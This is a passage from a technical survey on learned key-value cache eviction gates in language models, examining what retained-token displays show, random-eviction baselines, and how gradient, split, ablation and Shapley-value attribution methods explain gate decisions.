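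Punctuation can therefore score low on average although a few heads select it. Qwen3-4B has 288 heads with their own caches, 8 in each of 36 layers. Suppose a full stop has a $\beta$ of 0.999 in ten of them and 0.5 in the rest, for an average of 0.52, while another token has 0.6 in all of them. Twenty tokens later, the full stop's score is still 0.98 in ten heads, but the other token's score is 0.00004 in every head, so the other token will probably disappear from the whole model first despite its higher average.

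Color scales and tables of scores can also mislead near the top of the range. A score with $\beta = 0.999$ halves after 693 tokens, while one with $\beta = 0.9999$ halves after 6,931. These values of $\beta$ look identical on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference could determine whether an entry survives a long answer. Showing lifetimes for each head would be more informative than showing average scores.

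### Later word pieces mask earlier ones

Selective Attention gives more specific evidence, because it shows which token masks which. Leviathan and colleagues show one layer of a trained model on a short passage of ordinary language, where the last piece of a word or name masks the earlier pieces. The tokenizer splits "Barack Obama" into "bar", "ack" and "obama". "ack" masks "bar", and "obama" masks both. They explain that "bar" is ambiguous until the later pieces settle its meaning, so masking it may help the model process later tokens. In the same passage, "after" masks "a" and "day", and they tentatively suggest that the model no longer needed the detail.

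By the time the model reaches "obama", the hidden state there can represent the whole name, which makes earlier pieces such as "bar" redundant. This resembles supersession, except that "bar" has not become false. A display shows the same mask whether a value is outdated or has been absorbed into a later hidden state.

The mask is also hard to separate from ordinary attention, because each token most strongly masks the tokens that an existing head gives the highest logits. A head that links the pieces of a word could produce the displayed pattern without representing which pieces are still needed. The reason for a mask is clearer in a constructed string-copying task, where the model kept the whole string until copying began and then masked each element while copying it. Unlike ordinary prose, this task determines when an element stops being useful.

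Leviathan and colleagues also compared the layers of a 12-layer model. On one example text, layer 6 masked very little and layer 2 masked heavily. Layers 1, 4 and 9 masked most tokens but left a few unmasked for a long time, so they did not act as simple recency windows. The amount of masking in each layer stayed similar when averaged over 1,000 texts, and sometimes across training runs. However, the average does not show which words a layer masks, because each position holds a different word in each text.

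### How recent the surviving entries are

Gu and colleagues compared the entries kept by the IndexMem++ gate on Qwen3-8B with the most recent entries, using an average budget of 2,048 entries per head. They tested eight reasoning traces on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and eight records of a software-engineering agent, each up to 8K tokens. Setting aside the opening tokens, the latest 128 tokens and the summary slots left 1,852 places per head for the gate to fill. The entries in these places overlapped with an equal number of the most recent entries by 52.5% on the mathematics traces and 48.4% on the agent records, compared with 100% for a pure recency rule.

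An overlap of about half may look like a moderate preference for recent text. But random eviction would give a higher figure. If a head with room for $B$ entries deletes one at random whenever a new one arrives, an entry survives $n$ deletions with probability of about $e^{-n/B}$. The share of the cache that comes from the latest $B$ positions is then

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=0}^{B-1} e^{-n/B} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$$

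The gate kept fewer recent entries than this random process would, so it must favor some older ones. The overlap does not show which older entries the gate kept or why.

The older entries appear to help. Gu and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the next 256 assistant-written tokens in each of sixteen records, and it did better with the gate than with the recency rule on every record. When the model generated its own solutions to the 30 AIME25 problems, with eight attempts at each, it solved 59.2% with the gate, 12.1% with the recency rule and 65.4% with the full cache.

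### Early facts that stayed in the cache

Gu and colleagues also looked for facts that an issue description stated early and the agent used later, between 4K and 8K tokens into the record. They found 39 such facts in 17 of 25 agent records. The gate had kept all 39 in the cache when the agent used them, whereas the recency rule had dropped the original entries of 37. This is some evidence that the gate recognizes important facts, though three details weaken it.

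The gate also kept the facts that the agent never used. All 111 were in the cache at 4K tokens and 109 at 8K, so the gate did not distinguish them from the facts that the agent would use.

The criterion for "in the cache" was loose as well. A fact counted if each of its main tokens had a copy in at least one head of one layer, and different heads could hold different tokens. The 36 layers together held copies of 99.9% of the positions the gate could choose from, so nearly anything in the text would have passed. Random eviction would pass too. With room for 1,852 entries, one head retains an early token at 8K with a probability of about 3.5%. If all 288 heads choose independently, the chance that they have all evicted it is below one in 20,000. The recency rule fails this test because its heads all keep mostly the same recent tokens.

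A cached copy may also be of little use. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, planted a made-up fact in reasoning traces and controlled which of Qwen3-4B's eight key-value heads kept it. The model recalled the fact in 3% of trials when only the best single head kept it, 60% with two heads, 83% with three and 99% with all eight. In the agent records, 30 of the 39 facts were complete within one layer and 16 within one head. These stricter counts are more impressive, but Gu and colleagues give no random baseline for them. Of the 39 facts, 23 also reappeared in full later in the record, so the agent may have relied on a later copy.

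### Token type, position and frequency

In the TRIM-KV display, "walk" and "minutes" are content words from a problem statement. They also appear near the start of the text, and a solution is likely to repeat them. A gate could therefore give them high scores whether it responds to meaning, position or repetition.

A gate that responds only to position can appear to prefer content words when tokens are counted by type. Suppose a problem statement has 100 tokens, 60 of them content words, and the reasoning after it has 900 tokens, 300 of them content words. A gate that ignores word type keeps the whole problem statement and a random tenth of the reasoning. Overall, it keeps 90 of the 360 content words (25%) and 100 of the 640 other tokens (16%), but it keeps both types at the same rate within the problem statement and within the reasoning.

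A gate can respond to a token's position even if its designers never supply position as an input. Kolawole and Smith (2026), in *EPIKV*, measured how much the hidden state changes from one token to the next while a model reasons. As a trace got longer, the change shrank at one layer and grew at another, regardless of how much the tokens contributed. Every hidden-state signal they measured drifted similarly. They warn that a score based on raw magnitudes partly tracks position, and that correlations pooled over whole traces overstate how well such a score ranks tokens within a trace. To correct for this, they compared each token with the 64 most recent ones. Gates that take hidden states as input have access to the same drift, but nobody seems to have measured how much they use it.

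Studies of retained tokens need to compare entries of similar age, as a result from Gu and colleagues shows. In all 53 traces, neighboring layers kept more similar sets of positions than distant layers did. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the similarity of neighboring layers in the agent records was 0.512, and a random selection with the same head capacities and roughly the same ages gave 0.513. Capacity and age can therefore explain how similar neighboring layers are, which might otherwise be taken as evidence that they select for the same content. They do not fully explain the similarity between two heads in the same layer, which was 0.372, compared with 0.212 for the random selection. One possible explanation is that both heads respond to the same content, since their scores come from the same hidden state.

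### Random eviction as a control

Even if a gate really does tend to keep certain tokens, this may not improve the model's answers. Random eviction provides a test because it selects at random from the tokens it may delete. Wang and colleagues' random method, mentioned in the previous section, protects the prompt. It performed about as well as the best of four hand-written scoring rules on four reasoning models and a range of mathematics, science and coding tasks.

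Most of the differences among those rules came from how well they preserved the prompt. On 500 mathematics problems with a budget of 1,024, Qwen3-4B solved 45.9% with random eviction when the prompt was unprotected and 87.4% when it was protected. Protecting the prompt also raised the score from 70.3% to 82.9% with SnapKV, which evicts based on recent attention, and from 24.6% to 84.3% with a plain recency window. The problem statement appears once and the model cannot recover it after deletion, but the model tends to restate intermediate results it still needs. Much of TRIM-KV's benefit may therefore come from the heads that keep the problem statement, and little from finer preferences for certain words or symbols. This is a guess, because Bui and colleagues did not include random eviction among their baselines.

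Random eviction with a protected prompt would also look sensible in a display of the retained tokens. At a budget of 1,024, each round of eviction removes about 6% of the older entries at random, so tokens that have gone through more rounds are less likely to remain. Each head still holds 19% of the tokens between 1,000 and 2,000 positions back. The display would show an intact problem statement, a dense band of recent tokens and scattered older ones. Several TRIM-KV heads show a similar combination of early and recent tokens.

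Wang and colleagues did not test learned gates, but Gu and colleagues compared the random method with IndexMem++ on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the share of attempts that reached the right answer.

| | Math500, budget 1,024 | Math500, budget 512 | AIME25, budget 2,048 | AIME25, budget 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Random, prompt kept | 0.869 | 0.784 | 0.388 | 0.221 |
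| IndexMem++ | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.600 | 0.450 |

On Math500, the random method beat the gate at the larger budget and trailed it by one point at the smaller one, a gap too small to mean much with two attempts per problem. On AIME25, the gate was far ahead at both budgets, so its ranking clearly helps on hard problems with long solutions.

The random method's win at the larger budget is doubtful. The rows come from separate runs with different prompts and sampling settings, and on Math500 the random method could generate up to about twice as many tokens. The full-cache score is also suspiciously low. Gu and colleagues measured 83.2% with a model between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B in size, while Wang and colleagues measured 93.9% and 95.1% with those two models on the same problems. In Wang and colleagues' tests, random eviction at this budget lowered the score by 6.5 points on the smaller model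 and 8.1 on the larger one. IndexMem++ lost only 0.8 points relative to the full cache in its own set-up. The random method's apparent lead over both the gate and the full cache may therefore come from differences in how the two groups ran their tests.

The usefulness of a scoring rule also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues stated a passcode once and asked for it after 57 rounds of eviction. Random eviction never recovered it. R-KV, a rule that penalizes keys similar to others in the cache, recovered it in 84% of trials, while TriAttention, the strongest hand-written rule on the reasoning benchmarks, recovered it in 1.6%. Tests with overwritten values are probably closer to the passcode test than to the benchmarks, because the text may state the current value only once. A gate's success on mathematics problems therefore does not reliably predict how it handles such values.

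### Sensible choices and endless answers

Kolawole and Smith report a case where retention looked sensible but results were worse. Their score is a fixed formula, not a learned gate. When the model generates a token, the formula scores it by how sharply the hidden state changes at one layer minus how sharply it changes at another. In one mathematics trace they show, a version of their method that ranks tokens by this score kept the concluded steps and the key insight and evicted the connecting prose. The model reached the correct answer on that trace.

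Across 495 problems, the same version did clearly worse than no eviction. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a budget of 1,024, errors rose from 149 to 182. Kolawole and Smith divided the errors into finished wrong answers and answers that ran to the limit of 8,192 tokens. Finished wrong answers stayed at 60, while unfinished ones rose from 89 to 122, accounting for the entire increase. In one unfinished answer, the model found the correct answer, 2220, repeated "which is 2220" 279 times and then wrote the digit 2 until it hit the limit.

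The full method also takes into account which cached tokens match the model's latest queries, and it uses the whole budget. With both changes, errors fell to 147 and unfinished answers to 91, about the same as without eviction. Filling the unused part of the budget with the next-best tokens by the fixed score instead made looping worse in most of the tests. The displayed trace did not reveal this problem, because the kept tokens looked important but the fixed score did not account for what the model was still using.

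These results do not carry over directly to learned gates. IndexMem++ also fixes each token's score when the token is written to the cache, apart from decay. Yet in tests by Gu and colleagues, its Math500 answers averaged 5,423 tokens at a budget of 512, compared with 5,258 for the full cache under the same length limit. If many more of its answers had looped, the average would have been higher. Fixing scores at writing therefore does not have to cause loops, and the difference between the two methods must come from what their scores respond to or how the methods use those scores.

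## Attribution by gradients and by splitting the gate's input

A gate's score shows what the gate responds to more directly than a list of surviving tokens does. The gate is a small function, and anyone with its weights can calculate how the score changes with each number in its input.

### From gradients to integrated gradients

Let $s(x)$ be the score of a gate with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The gradient $\partial s / \partial x_k$ is the rate at which the score changes when $x_k$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. A steep gradient alone does not explain a decision, because the input may have the same value as in a typical entry. Gradient times input therefore multiplies the gradient by the input's difference from a reference value $x'_k$, giving $(x_k - x'_k)\,\partial s/\partial x_k$. If $s$ is linear, these products add up exactly to $s(x) - s(x')$.

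If $s$ is curved, they can miss the change altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises until $x = 1$ and is flat afterwards. Going from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so $x$ gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input:

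$$\phi_k = (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient, 0.5, times the distance, 2, gives the full change of 1. The contributions always add up to $s(x) - s(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice a program sums the gradient at 20 to 300 points, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total against the actual difference.

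For text models they use an all-zero embedding as the reference because, they argue, training tends to shrink the embeddings of unimportant words. This argument does not carry over to gates. The input to the gate of Gu and colleagues is a normalized hidden state, which has roughly constant length, so a zero vector is unlike any input the gate receives in use. The lowest-scoring surviving entry, suggested earlier as the reference for explaining an eviction, is a real input, but the straight line between two real inputs still passes through unrealistic ones. For example, the midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.71. Interpolating before the normalization step avoids this problem.

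Integrated gradients can also divide credit in a debatable way when inputs work together. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a reference of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients assigns the entire change to $x_1$, the smaller input. The Shapley method, which switches inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results somewhat subjective. The choice matters for supersession, which requires a later entry to concern the same item and give a different value. A gate that detected supersession would have to use both facts, and the division of credit between them would depend on the attribution method.

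The 2017 paper argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves uniqueness under four other sets of conditions. These proofs show which assumptions lead to the method, but a user still has to decide whether those assumptions suit the question.

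### Splitting a linear gate exactly

A hidden state is a running sum. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and its feed-forward network to the vector it received. The hidden state of token $i$ is therefore the token's embedding $e_i$ plus everything that the layers so far have added. Li's gate computes $z_i = w \cdot h_i + b$ and passes it through a sigmoid. With $a_i^{(l,k)}$ for the output of head $k$ in layer $l$ and $f_i^{(l)}$ for the output of that layer's feed-forward network, the value before the sigmoid is

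$$z_i = b + w \cdot e_i + \sum_{l,k} w \cdot a_i^{(l,k)} + \sum_l w \cdot f_i^{(l)}$$

This split is exact. Each head's term can be split further into one part for every token the head attended to, because a head's output is an attention-weighted sum over tokens.

Li's softmax model with standard position encoding deletes entries whose gate value is below 0.01, which corresponds to $z_i < -4.6$. The bias $b$ is 5 at the start of training. If it stayed there, the other terms would have to total less than −9.6 for a deletion, and the split would show which heads and layers contributed to that total. The bias cancels when comparing two entries from the same gate. Integrated gradients gives the same proportions for this gate even when applied after the sigmoid, because the sigmoid's slope multiplies every term equally.

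When a gate's input is normalized, the contributions in an exact split still add up to the right total, but they do not predict what the total would be without one of the components. In Çakar and Pehlevan's implementation of DMS, which follows the official code, the gate is a linear projection of the normalized hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is the sum of $(3, 0)$ from one head and $(0, 4)$ from another, normalization divides it by its length of 5, and the gate uses only the first coordinate. The result is 0.6, and an exact split assigns all of it to the first head. Without the second head, the length would have been 3 and the result 1, so the second head lowered the result by 0.4 even though the split assigns it nothing.

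The output of a multilayer gate cannot always be divided among heads in a unique way. Suppose one unit in the gate computes $\max(0, u + v - 1)$, where $u$ and $v$ are contributions from two heads. The unit outputs 1 when both are 1, and 0 when one is 1 and the other is 0. Each head therefore contributes 0 if it is added alone and 1 if it is removed from the pair, while integrated gradients from a zero reference assigns each 1/2. All three answers are correct, but for different questions. TRIM-KV's gate has 512 hidden units and IndexMem++'s has 256, so such interactions are possible in both. Both research groups got better results with multilayer gates than with linear ones, which are easier to explain.

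### Saturation and the logarithm of the lifetime

TRIM-KV's starting bias of 18 adds a second difficulty. The slope of the sigmoid at that value is

$$\sigma'(18) = \sigma(18)\,\big(1 - \sigma(18)\big) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-8}$$

Every gradient of $\beta_i$ with respect to the hidden state contains this factor, so all inputs look irrelevant. The computed slope may even be exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, $\sigma(18)$ rounds to 1, so a program that calculates the slope as $\beta(1-\beta)$ returns 0. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for language models, every $\beta$ above about 0.998 rounds to 1. Li's starting bias of 5 gives a milder case, with a slope of 0.0066.

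Training moves the TRIM-KV gate out of the flattest region. For their mathematics models, Bui and colleagues penalize a total score above 256. If every entry had the same $\beta$, the total over a long text would approach $1/(1-\beta)$. Staying within 256 would require a $\beta$ of at most 0.9961, which corresponds to a pre-sigmoid value of about 5.5 and a slope of 0.004. Entries that the gate keeps much longer than average would still be on a nearly flat part of the sigmoid.

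The solution is to attribute the pre-sigmoid value $z$ instead of $\beta$. This value also has a simple meaning. If we define an entry's lifetime $T$ as the number of tokens after which its score has fallen to $1/e$, or 37%, then $\beta^T = 1/e$, and

$$T = \frac{1}{-\log \beta} = \frac{1}{\log(1 + e^{-z})} \approx e^{z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log T \approx z$$

The approximation holds when $e^{-z}$ is small, that is, when $\beta$ is close to 1. Adding 1 to $z$ multiplies the lifetime by about 2.7.

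| $\beta$ | $z$ | Lifetime in tokens | Slope of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 19.5 | 0.0475 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | about 1,000 | 0.0010 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | about 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999999985 | 18 | about 66 million | 0.000000015 |

If a head adds 0.1 to $z$ for two entries, one with a $\beta$ of 0.999 and one with 0.9999, it lengthens both lifetimes by about 10%. Attribution of $\beta$ would credit the head with ten times as much for the first entry as for the second, only because the sigmoid is steeper at 0.999.

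Working with lifetimes also simplifies the role of age. The logarithm of a TRIM-KV score is $-\text{age}/T$, where $T$ is the lifetime, so the gate evicts the entry with the largest ratio of age to lifetime. In the earlier two-entry example, entry A was 100 tokens old with a lifetime of 99.5, and entry B was 10 tokens old with a lifetime of 19.5. The ratios are 1.005 and 0.513, so A is evicted. Taking the logarithm of each ratio keeps the ranking and turns the ratio into a difference between an age term and a lifetime term. A's greater age then contributes 2.30 towards its eviction, and its longer lifetime contributes 1.63 against. These contributions are the same whichever input changes first, which was not true when splitting the logarithm of the score. Attribution can then divide the lifetime part further among the contents of the two hidden states.

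### From the hidden state back to earlier words

An attribution to the hidden state does not yet identify any words. Showing that the score of the 3 in `x=3` depends on an earlier `x=1`, for example, requires following the score back through the transformer. One way is to let the embeddings of the text move in a straight line from a reference text to the actual one. The hidden state then follows some curve. *Robust Attribution Regularization* treats integrated gradients as an integral along a curve, which allows attributions to an intermediate layer (*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) gives the formal result). With the chain rule, the share of $z_i$ that comes from token $j$ through coordinate $m$ of the hidden state is

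$$\phi_{jm} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial h_{im}}\, \left(\frac{\partial h_{im}}{\partial e_j} \cdot \frac{d e_j}{d\alpha}\right) d\alpha$$

Summing the attributions over all coordinates gives the total for a token, and summing over all tokens gives the total for a coordinate. For a creation-time gate, the attribution to every later token must be exactly zero, which is a useful check on the program.

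If a token raises the score through one coordinate and lowers it equally through another, its total is zero and the token appears irrelevant. Points along the line between the reference text and the input are mixtures of embeddings that don't correspond to any text. The result also depends on the choice of reference text.

The exact split of a linear gate is an alternative, but it loses other information. It divides a head's output among the positions the head attended to, treating the attention weights as fixed. Suppose a head at the 3 in `x=3` attends to the earlier `x=1` because both concern x. The split credits the content at `x=1` but not the x in `x=3`, without which the head would have attended elsewhere. Above the first layer, the vector at a position also contains information from earlier words, so credit for a position is not the same as credit for the word there.

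These losses would matter less if gates mostly used the current token, and one experiment bears on this indirectly. Gu and colleagues tried three ways of giving their gate extra access to earlier text, either the previous eight tokens or everything so far. The pilot scores changed by −0.78, +1.16 and −0.97 points, even though the gate had up to three times as many parameters. They infer that the hidden state already contains the history needed to judge redundancy. The result would be the same if history were of little use on this task. Attributing the gate's decisions to earlier words could help decide between the two explanations.

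Researchers sometimes describe a hidden state by learned features with readable labels instead of by its coordinates. The labels usually come from the texts in which a feature is active, which can be misleading. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied such features in GPT-2 small on a task about names. The more selectively a feature responded to one name, the less it tended to affect the model's prediction, with a correlation of −0.56. So even if a feature is active mainly on outdated values, researchers would still need to test whether the gate uses it.

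### Tests on language models

Integrated gradients did better than gradient times input in recent evaluations, but the results do not justify trusting either one without further tests. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masked tokens and measured the effect to compare methods that attribute the output of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to input tokens. On a combined measure of faithfulness, integrated gradients scored 14.57 to gradient times input's 8.69 on factual prompts, 61.61 to 29.15 on reading comprehension, and 11.12 to 1.69 on film reviews. The paper's own method did best on all three.

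Rankings of these methods are not stable. *ICE* (2026) tested seven models in six languages and found that measured faithfulness depended on the operation used to alter the text. Gradients scored higher than attention weights for LFM2 in French (73.4% to 59.6%) but slightly lower for Qwen in German (80.4% to 82.7%).

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested attributions to a model's internal components on twelve combinations of models and tasks. The test keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the others with their activations from a different input, and measures how well the model's original preference between two answers is preserved. Their method learns the ranking through training. At each step, it draws a random budget, partly suppresses the components outside it, and adjusts the scores to preserve the answer. This method outperformed tuned versions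 of gradient times input and integrated gradients. After a single training step, its scores are on average equivalent to a form of integrated gradients, so the advantage presumably comes from the later steps, which keep testing and correcting the ranking.

Arora and colleagues also cite a 2024 theorem that complete and linear attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, may do no better than random guessing at predicting how a sufficiently complex model responds to local changes in its input. Integrated gradients recovers the true coefficients of a linear function, so the risk is much smaller for a simple gate than for the transformer beneath it.

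None of these tests involved a memory gate. Their warnings apply mainly to tracing the hidden state back to words, which means going through the transformer up to the gate's layer. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that explaining a generated answer requires attributions across many generation steps, where noise can accumulate. A creation-time gate avoids this common difficulty because it computes its decay rate or magnitude in a single step, but the difficulty returns if the aim is to explain how an eviction affected a long answer.

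### NAMM and its inputs

The one published gradient analysis of a memory gate concerns NAMM (Neural Attention Memory Model), which Cetin, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI presented in *An Evolved Universal Transformer Memory* (2024). NAMM's only inputs about an entry are the entry's age and how much attention it has received from later queries. It does not read hidden states, keys or values.

NAMM treats the attention that an entry receives from successive queries as a signal over time. It cuts this signal into overlapping windows of 32 queries and applies a Fourier transform to each, which gives the strength of each of 17 frequencies. The lowest frequency reflects the total attention in the window, much like the sum that the H2O rule uses, and the highest reflects rapid changes from one query to the next. NAMM then takes a decaying average over the windows, which leaves 17 numbers per entry,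 and adds eight more that encode the entry's age.

A small attention layer then lets each stored entry draw on information only from newer entries, the reverse of ordinary attention. Cetin and colleagues chose this design so that a newer copy of a repeated word could lower the score of an older copy, but not the other way around. A final linear step produces the score, and NAMM evicts every entry that scores below zero. It repeats this process every 512 tokens.

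One gate with about 4,000 parameters serves all layers and heads. Cetin and colleagues trained it with an evolutionary algorithm that generates variants and favors those with better task results. Training needed no gradients, but the finished gate is an ordinary differentiable network. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, Llama 3 8B averaged 29.33 with NAMM and 28.86 with its full cache.

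### Gradients between stored entries

For a randomly chosen layer and prompt, Cetin and colleagues stored 1,024 tokens and computed the gradient of every score with respect to the features of every stored token:

$$G_{ij} = \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial v_j}, \qquad i, j = 1, \dots, 1024$$

Here $v_j$ is the feature vector of token $j$. Gradients were usually largest for $i = j$, so a token's score was most sensitive to its own features, but some later tokens also had a strong influence. Cetin and colleagues looked more closely at the first, highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tokens. For each, they calculated $v_i \cdot G_{ij}$, the rate at which the older token's score changes as the later token's features move in the direction of $v_i$. Apart from the spike for the token itself, most of the largest values were negative. They conclude that tokens compete, and that the gate favors tokens whose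 attention patterns differ from those of later ones.

A token's own features dominate partly because NAMM passes them directly to the final step as well as through the attention layer. Other tokens may still have a large combined effect. If each of 1,000 later tokens had one hundredth of the token's own influence, a change that affected all of them in the same direction could have ten times the effect of a similar change to the token itself.

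The negative values support some form of competition, at least for the three tokens, but it is less clear whether they show a preference for diversity. The 17 frequency strengths cannot be negative before normalization. If normalization only rescales them, a move in the direction of $v_i$ usually makes the later token's features larger as well as more similar to $v_i$. The older token might therefore lose score because the later one attracts more attention of any kind. Removing the part of the move that only scales $v_j$ would separate these explanations.

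A further analysis found that the gradients had a similar average size across all 17 frequencies, with many higher frequencies somewhat above the lowest, and that the age features had less total influence. Cetin and colleagues take this as evidence that the gate uses more than recency and summed attention. However, age could still have a substantial effect on eviction, because the gradients do not account for how much each feature varies between entries. Age can also affect the score by other routes, since an older entry has more newer entries to draw on.

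Although a later entry lowers the score of an earlier one, this competition can't identify outdated values by itself, because NAMM's input doesn't include variable names or values. The entry `x=1` is outdated in `y=7; x=1; x=3` but still current in `y=7; x=1; y=3`, and NAMM can treat it differently only if the transformer distributes its attention differently in the two texts. If queries about x put less attention on the 1 once the 3 has appeared, the gate can respond to the drop, but the transformer's attention then already separates the old value from the new one. If the transformer keeps attending to the 1, NAMM receives input like that for an entry still in use, and this is when the old value is most likely to cause errors.

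The gradients do not test for this difference, because they come from a passage-retrieval prompt, with no comparison between later tokens that replace a value and later tokens that do not. A negative gradient for `x=3` would be evidence of detection only if an equally recent and equally attended `y=3` had a weaker effect on the score of `x=1`. The gradients also describe small changes around the actual features, whereas an eviction depends on whether the score crosses zero. Integrated gradients could measure the full change in the score of `x=1` between the two texts, using one text's features as the reference for the other. This would take little compute for a gate of 4,000 parameters, but it would explain only how the gate responds to attention patterns, not how the transformer produced them.

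## Removing and swapping inputs

A gradient describes the effect of a small change. Researchers can also change an input outright, for example by clearing a flag or giving one entry the age of another, and recompute the score. The result shows what this gate uses or, if they retrain the gate after the change, what any gate could use.

### Ablation, permutation and retraining

Ablation replaces one input of a trained gate with a fixed value and measures how the scores, the evictions or the model's answers change. Permutation shuffles the input's values among entries, so each value remains typical but belongs to the wrong entry. Gu and colleagues shuffled budgets among heads in this way. Both methods show which inputs an existing gate uses. Retraining without an input produces a new gate that never receives it. The new gate can learn to rely on other inputs, so comparing it with the original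 shows whether gates of that kind need the missing input for the task.

Fixing an input in a trained gate and retraining the gate without that input can give completely different results. Suppose a trained gate scores each entry as 1 − 0.6 × flag and ignores its age, and that in the data, every entry older than ten tokens has the flag and no other entry does. Fixing the flag at 0 gives all entries the same score, so the gate can no longer rank them, while fixing the age changes nothing. But a gate trained without the flag can learn to give lower scores to entries older than ten tokens, which separates the two groups just as well. The task therefore doesn't require the flag, even though the existing gate depends entirely on it. Age and supersession are also hard to separate in SleepGate's test data.

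### Shapley values

Changing inputs one at a time can miss the effect of inputs that work together, and the results can depend on the order of the changes. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over all orders. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the gate's score when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the others have their reference values. The Shapley value of input $k$ is

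$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The last factor is the effect of switching on $k$ when the inputs in $S$ are already on. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $k$. The values add up to the difference between the actual score and the reference score.

Shapley values describe an existing gate if $v(S)$ is that gate's score. They describe what gates of this kind can learn from each input if $v(S)$ is instead the performance of a new gate trained only on the inputs in $S$. SleepGate's gate has seven inputs, so there are $2^7 = 128$ possible sets. Computing 128 scores takes almost no time, but training 128 gates is a substantial experiment.

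The earlier TRIM-KV example has two inputs, the entry's age and the decay rate that the gate computes from its content. Entry A has $\beta = 0.99$ and age 100, entry B has $\beta = 0.95$ and age 10, and the gate evicts A. With B as the reference, the difference in log score splits as follows:

| Order of changes | Content (decay rate) | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content first | +0.41 | −0.90 | −0.49 |
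| Age first | +4.12 | −4.62 | −0.49 |
| Shapley value (average) | +2.27 | −2.76 | −0.49 |

The averages do not depend on an arbitrary order, but neither is the effect of an actual change. Starting from B, switching only to A's content adds 0.41, and switching only to A's age subtracts 4.62. These effects sum to −4.20, but switching both inputs gives −0.49. The remaining +3.71 is an interaction between the inputs, because a slower decay preserves more of the score when the entry is older. The Shapley value assigns half of this interaction to each input. Reporting the two separate effects and the interaction would be more informative than +2.27 and −2.76 alone.

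Integrated gradients gives the same averages here. The log score is age times $\log \beta$, so the gradient for each factor is the other factor, which averages to its midpoint along the straight line. Averaging also leaves the choice of scale open, because the two inputs interact in the log score but not in the logarithm of age divided by lifetime.

### Inputs computed from other inputs

Some of SleepGate's inputs are computed from others. Xie computes the signature, the vector meant to identify the item, from the entry's key and its neighbors, and computes the superseded flag from the signatures. The gate receives all three together.

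The effect of the key can therefore mean its direct effect or its total effect. Suppose an experimenter replaces the key of `x=1` with an unrelated one in the gate with score 1 − 0.1 × age − 0.6 × flag. If the flag stays at 1, the score does not change, and a Shapley split over the named inputs gives the key no credit. If the experimenter also recomputes the signature and the flag, the flag falls to 0 and the score rises by 0.6. The key has no direct effect on this gate but a large total effect, so researchers need to state which effect they measured in an attribution study.

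Removing the flag may also leave some of its information behind, because the gate still receives the entry's signature and an average over recent entries. If the recent entries mostly concern the same item, the old entry resembles that average, and a gate could learn to infer the flag from that. A retrained gate that did well without the flag might therefore still respond to supersession. To rule this out, an experimenter would also have to remove the attention total and the context summary and compute the signature from earlier keys only. The result would be a creation-time gate, which cannot detect later replacements.

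Xie's own ablation is much coarser because it removes the whole gate, leaving a "decay only" system that fades old keys. After five updates to an item, this system recalled the current value in 7.0% of trials, compared with 99.5% for SleepGate. The learned gate evidently matters, but the comparison cannot show which of its seven inputs is responsible.

For gates that read hidden states, ablating one coordinate at a time is risky too. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, compared the effect of deleting a group of neurons with the summed effects of deleting each neuron alone. In four small reasoning models, the two had opposite signs for 90% of the groups, and importance measurements became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons. The individual effects were too small to measure reliably, which probably explains much of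 the disagreement. A gate is far smaller than a language model, but the hidden state it reads also spreads information over many coordinates.

### Unrealistic combinations

Swapping inputs can create entries that would never occur. The largest numbers in the split above come from an entry with B's decay rate and A's age. Its score would be $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, and a full cache would almost certainly have evicted it long before then. An entry with A's decay rate and B's age is realistic, because A was in that state 90 tokens earlier. The Shapley value weights both entries equally.

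Shuffling SleepGate's flags could likewise mark the newest entry as superseded, although no later entry exists. Such an input never occurs in training, so the gate's response to it may reveal little about real evictions. Shuffling only among entries of the same age would avoid this. But if age fully determines the flag, as in the example at the start, entries of the same age share the same flag and shuffling changes nothing. No analysis of such data can separate the effects of age and the flag without creating unrealistic entries.

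Editing the text is safer because every key, signature, flag and attention total changes consistently when the transformer runs again with, for example, `x=3` changed to `y=3`. However, because many inputs change at once, the edit shows whether the gate responds to the replacement but not which input carries the information.

### Impossibility results

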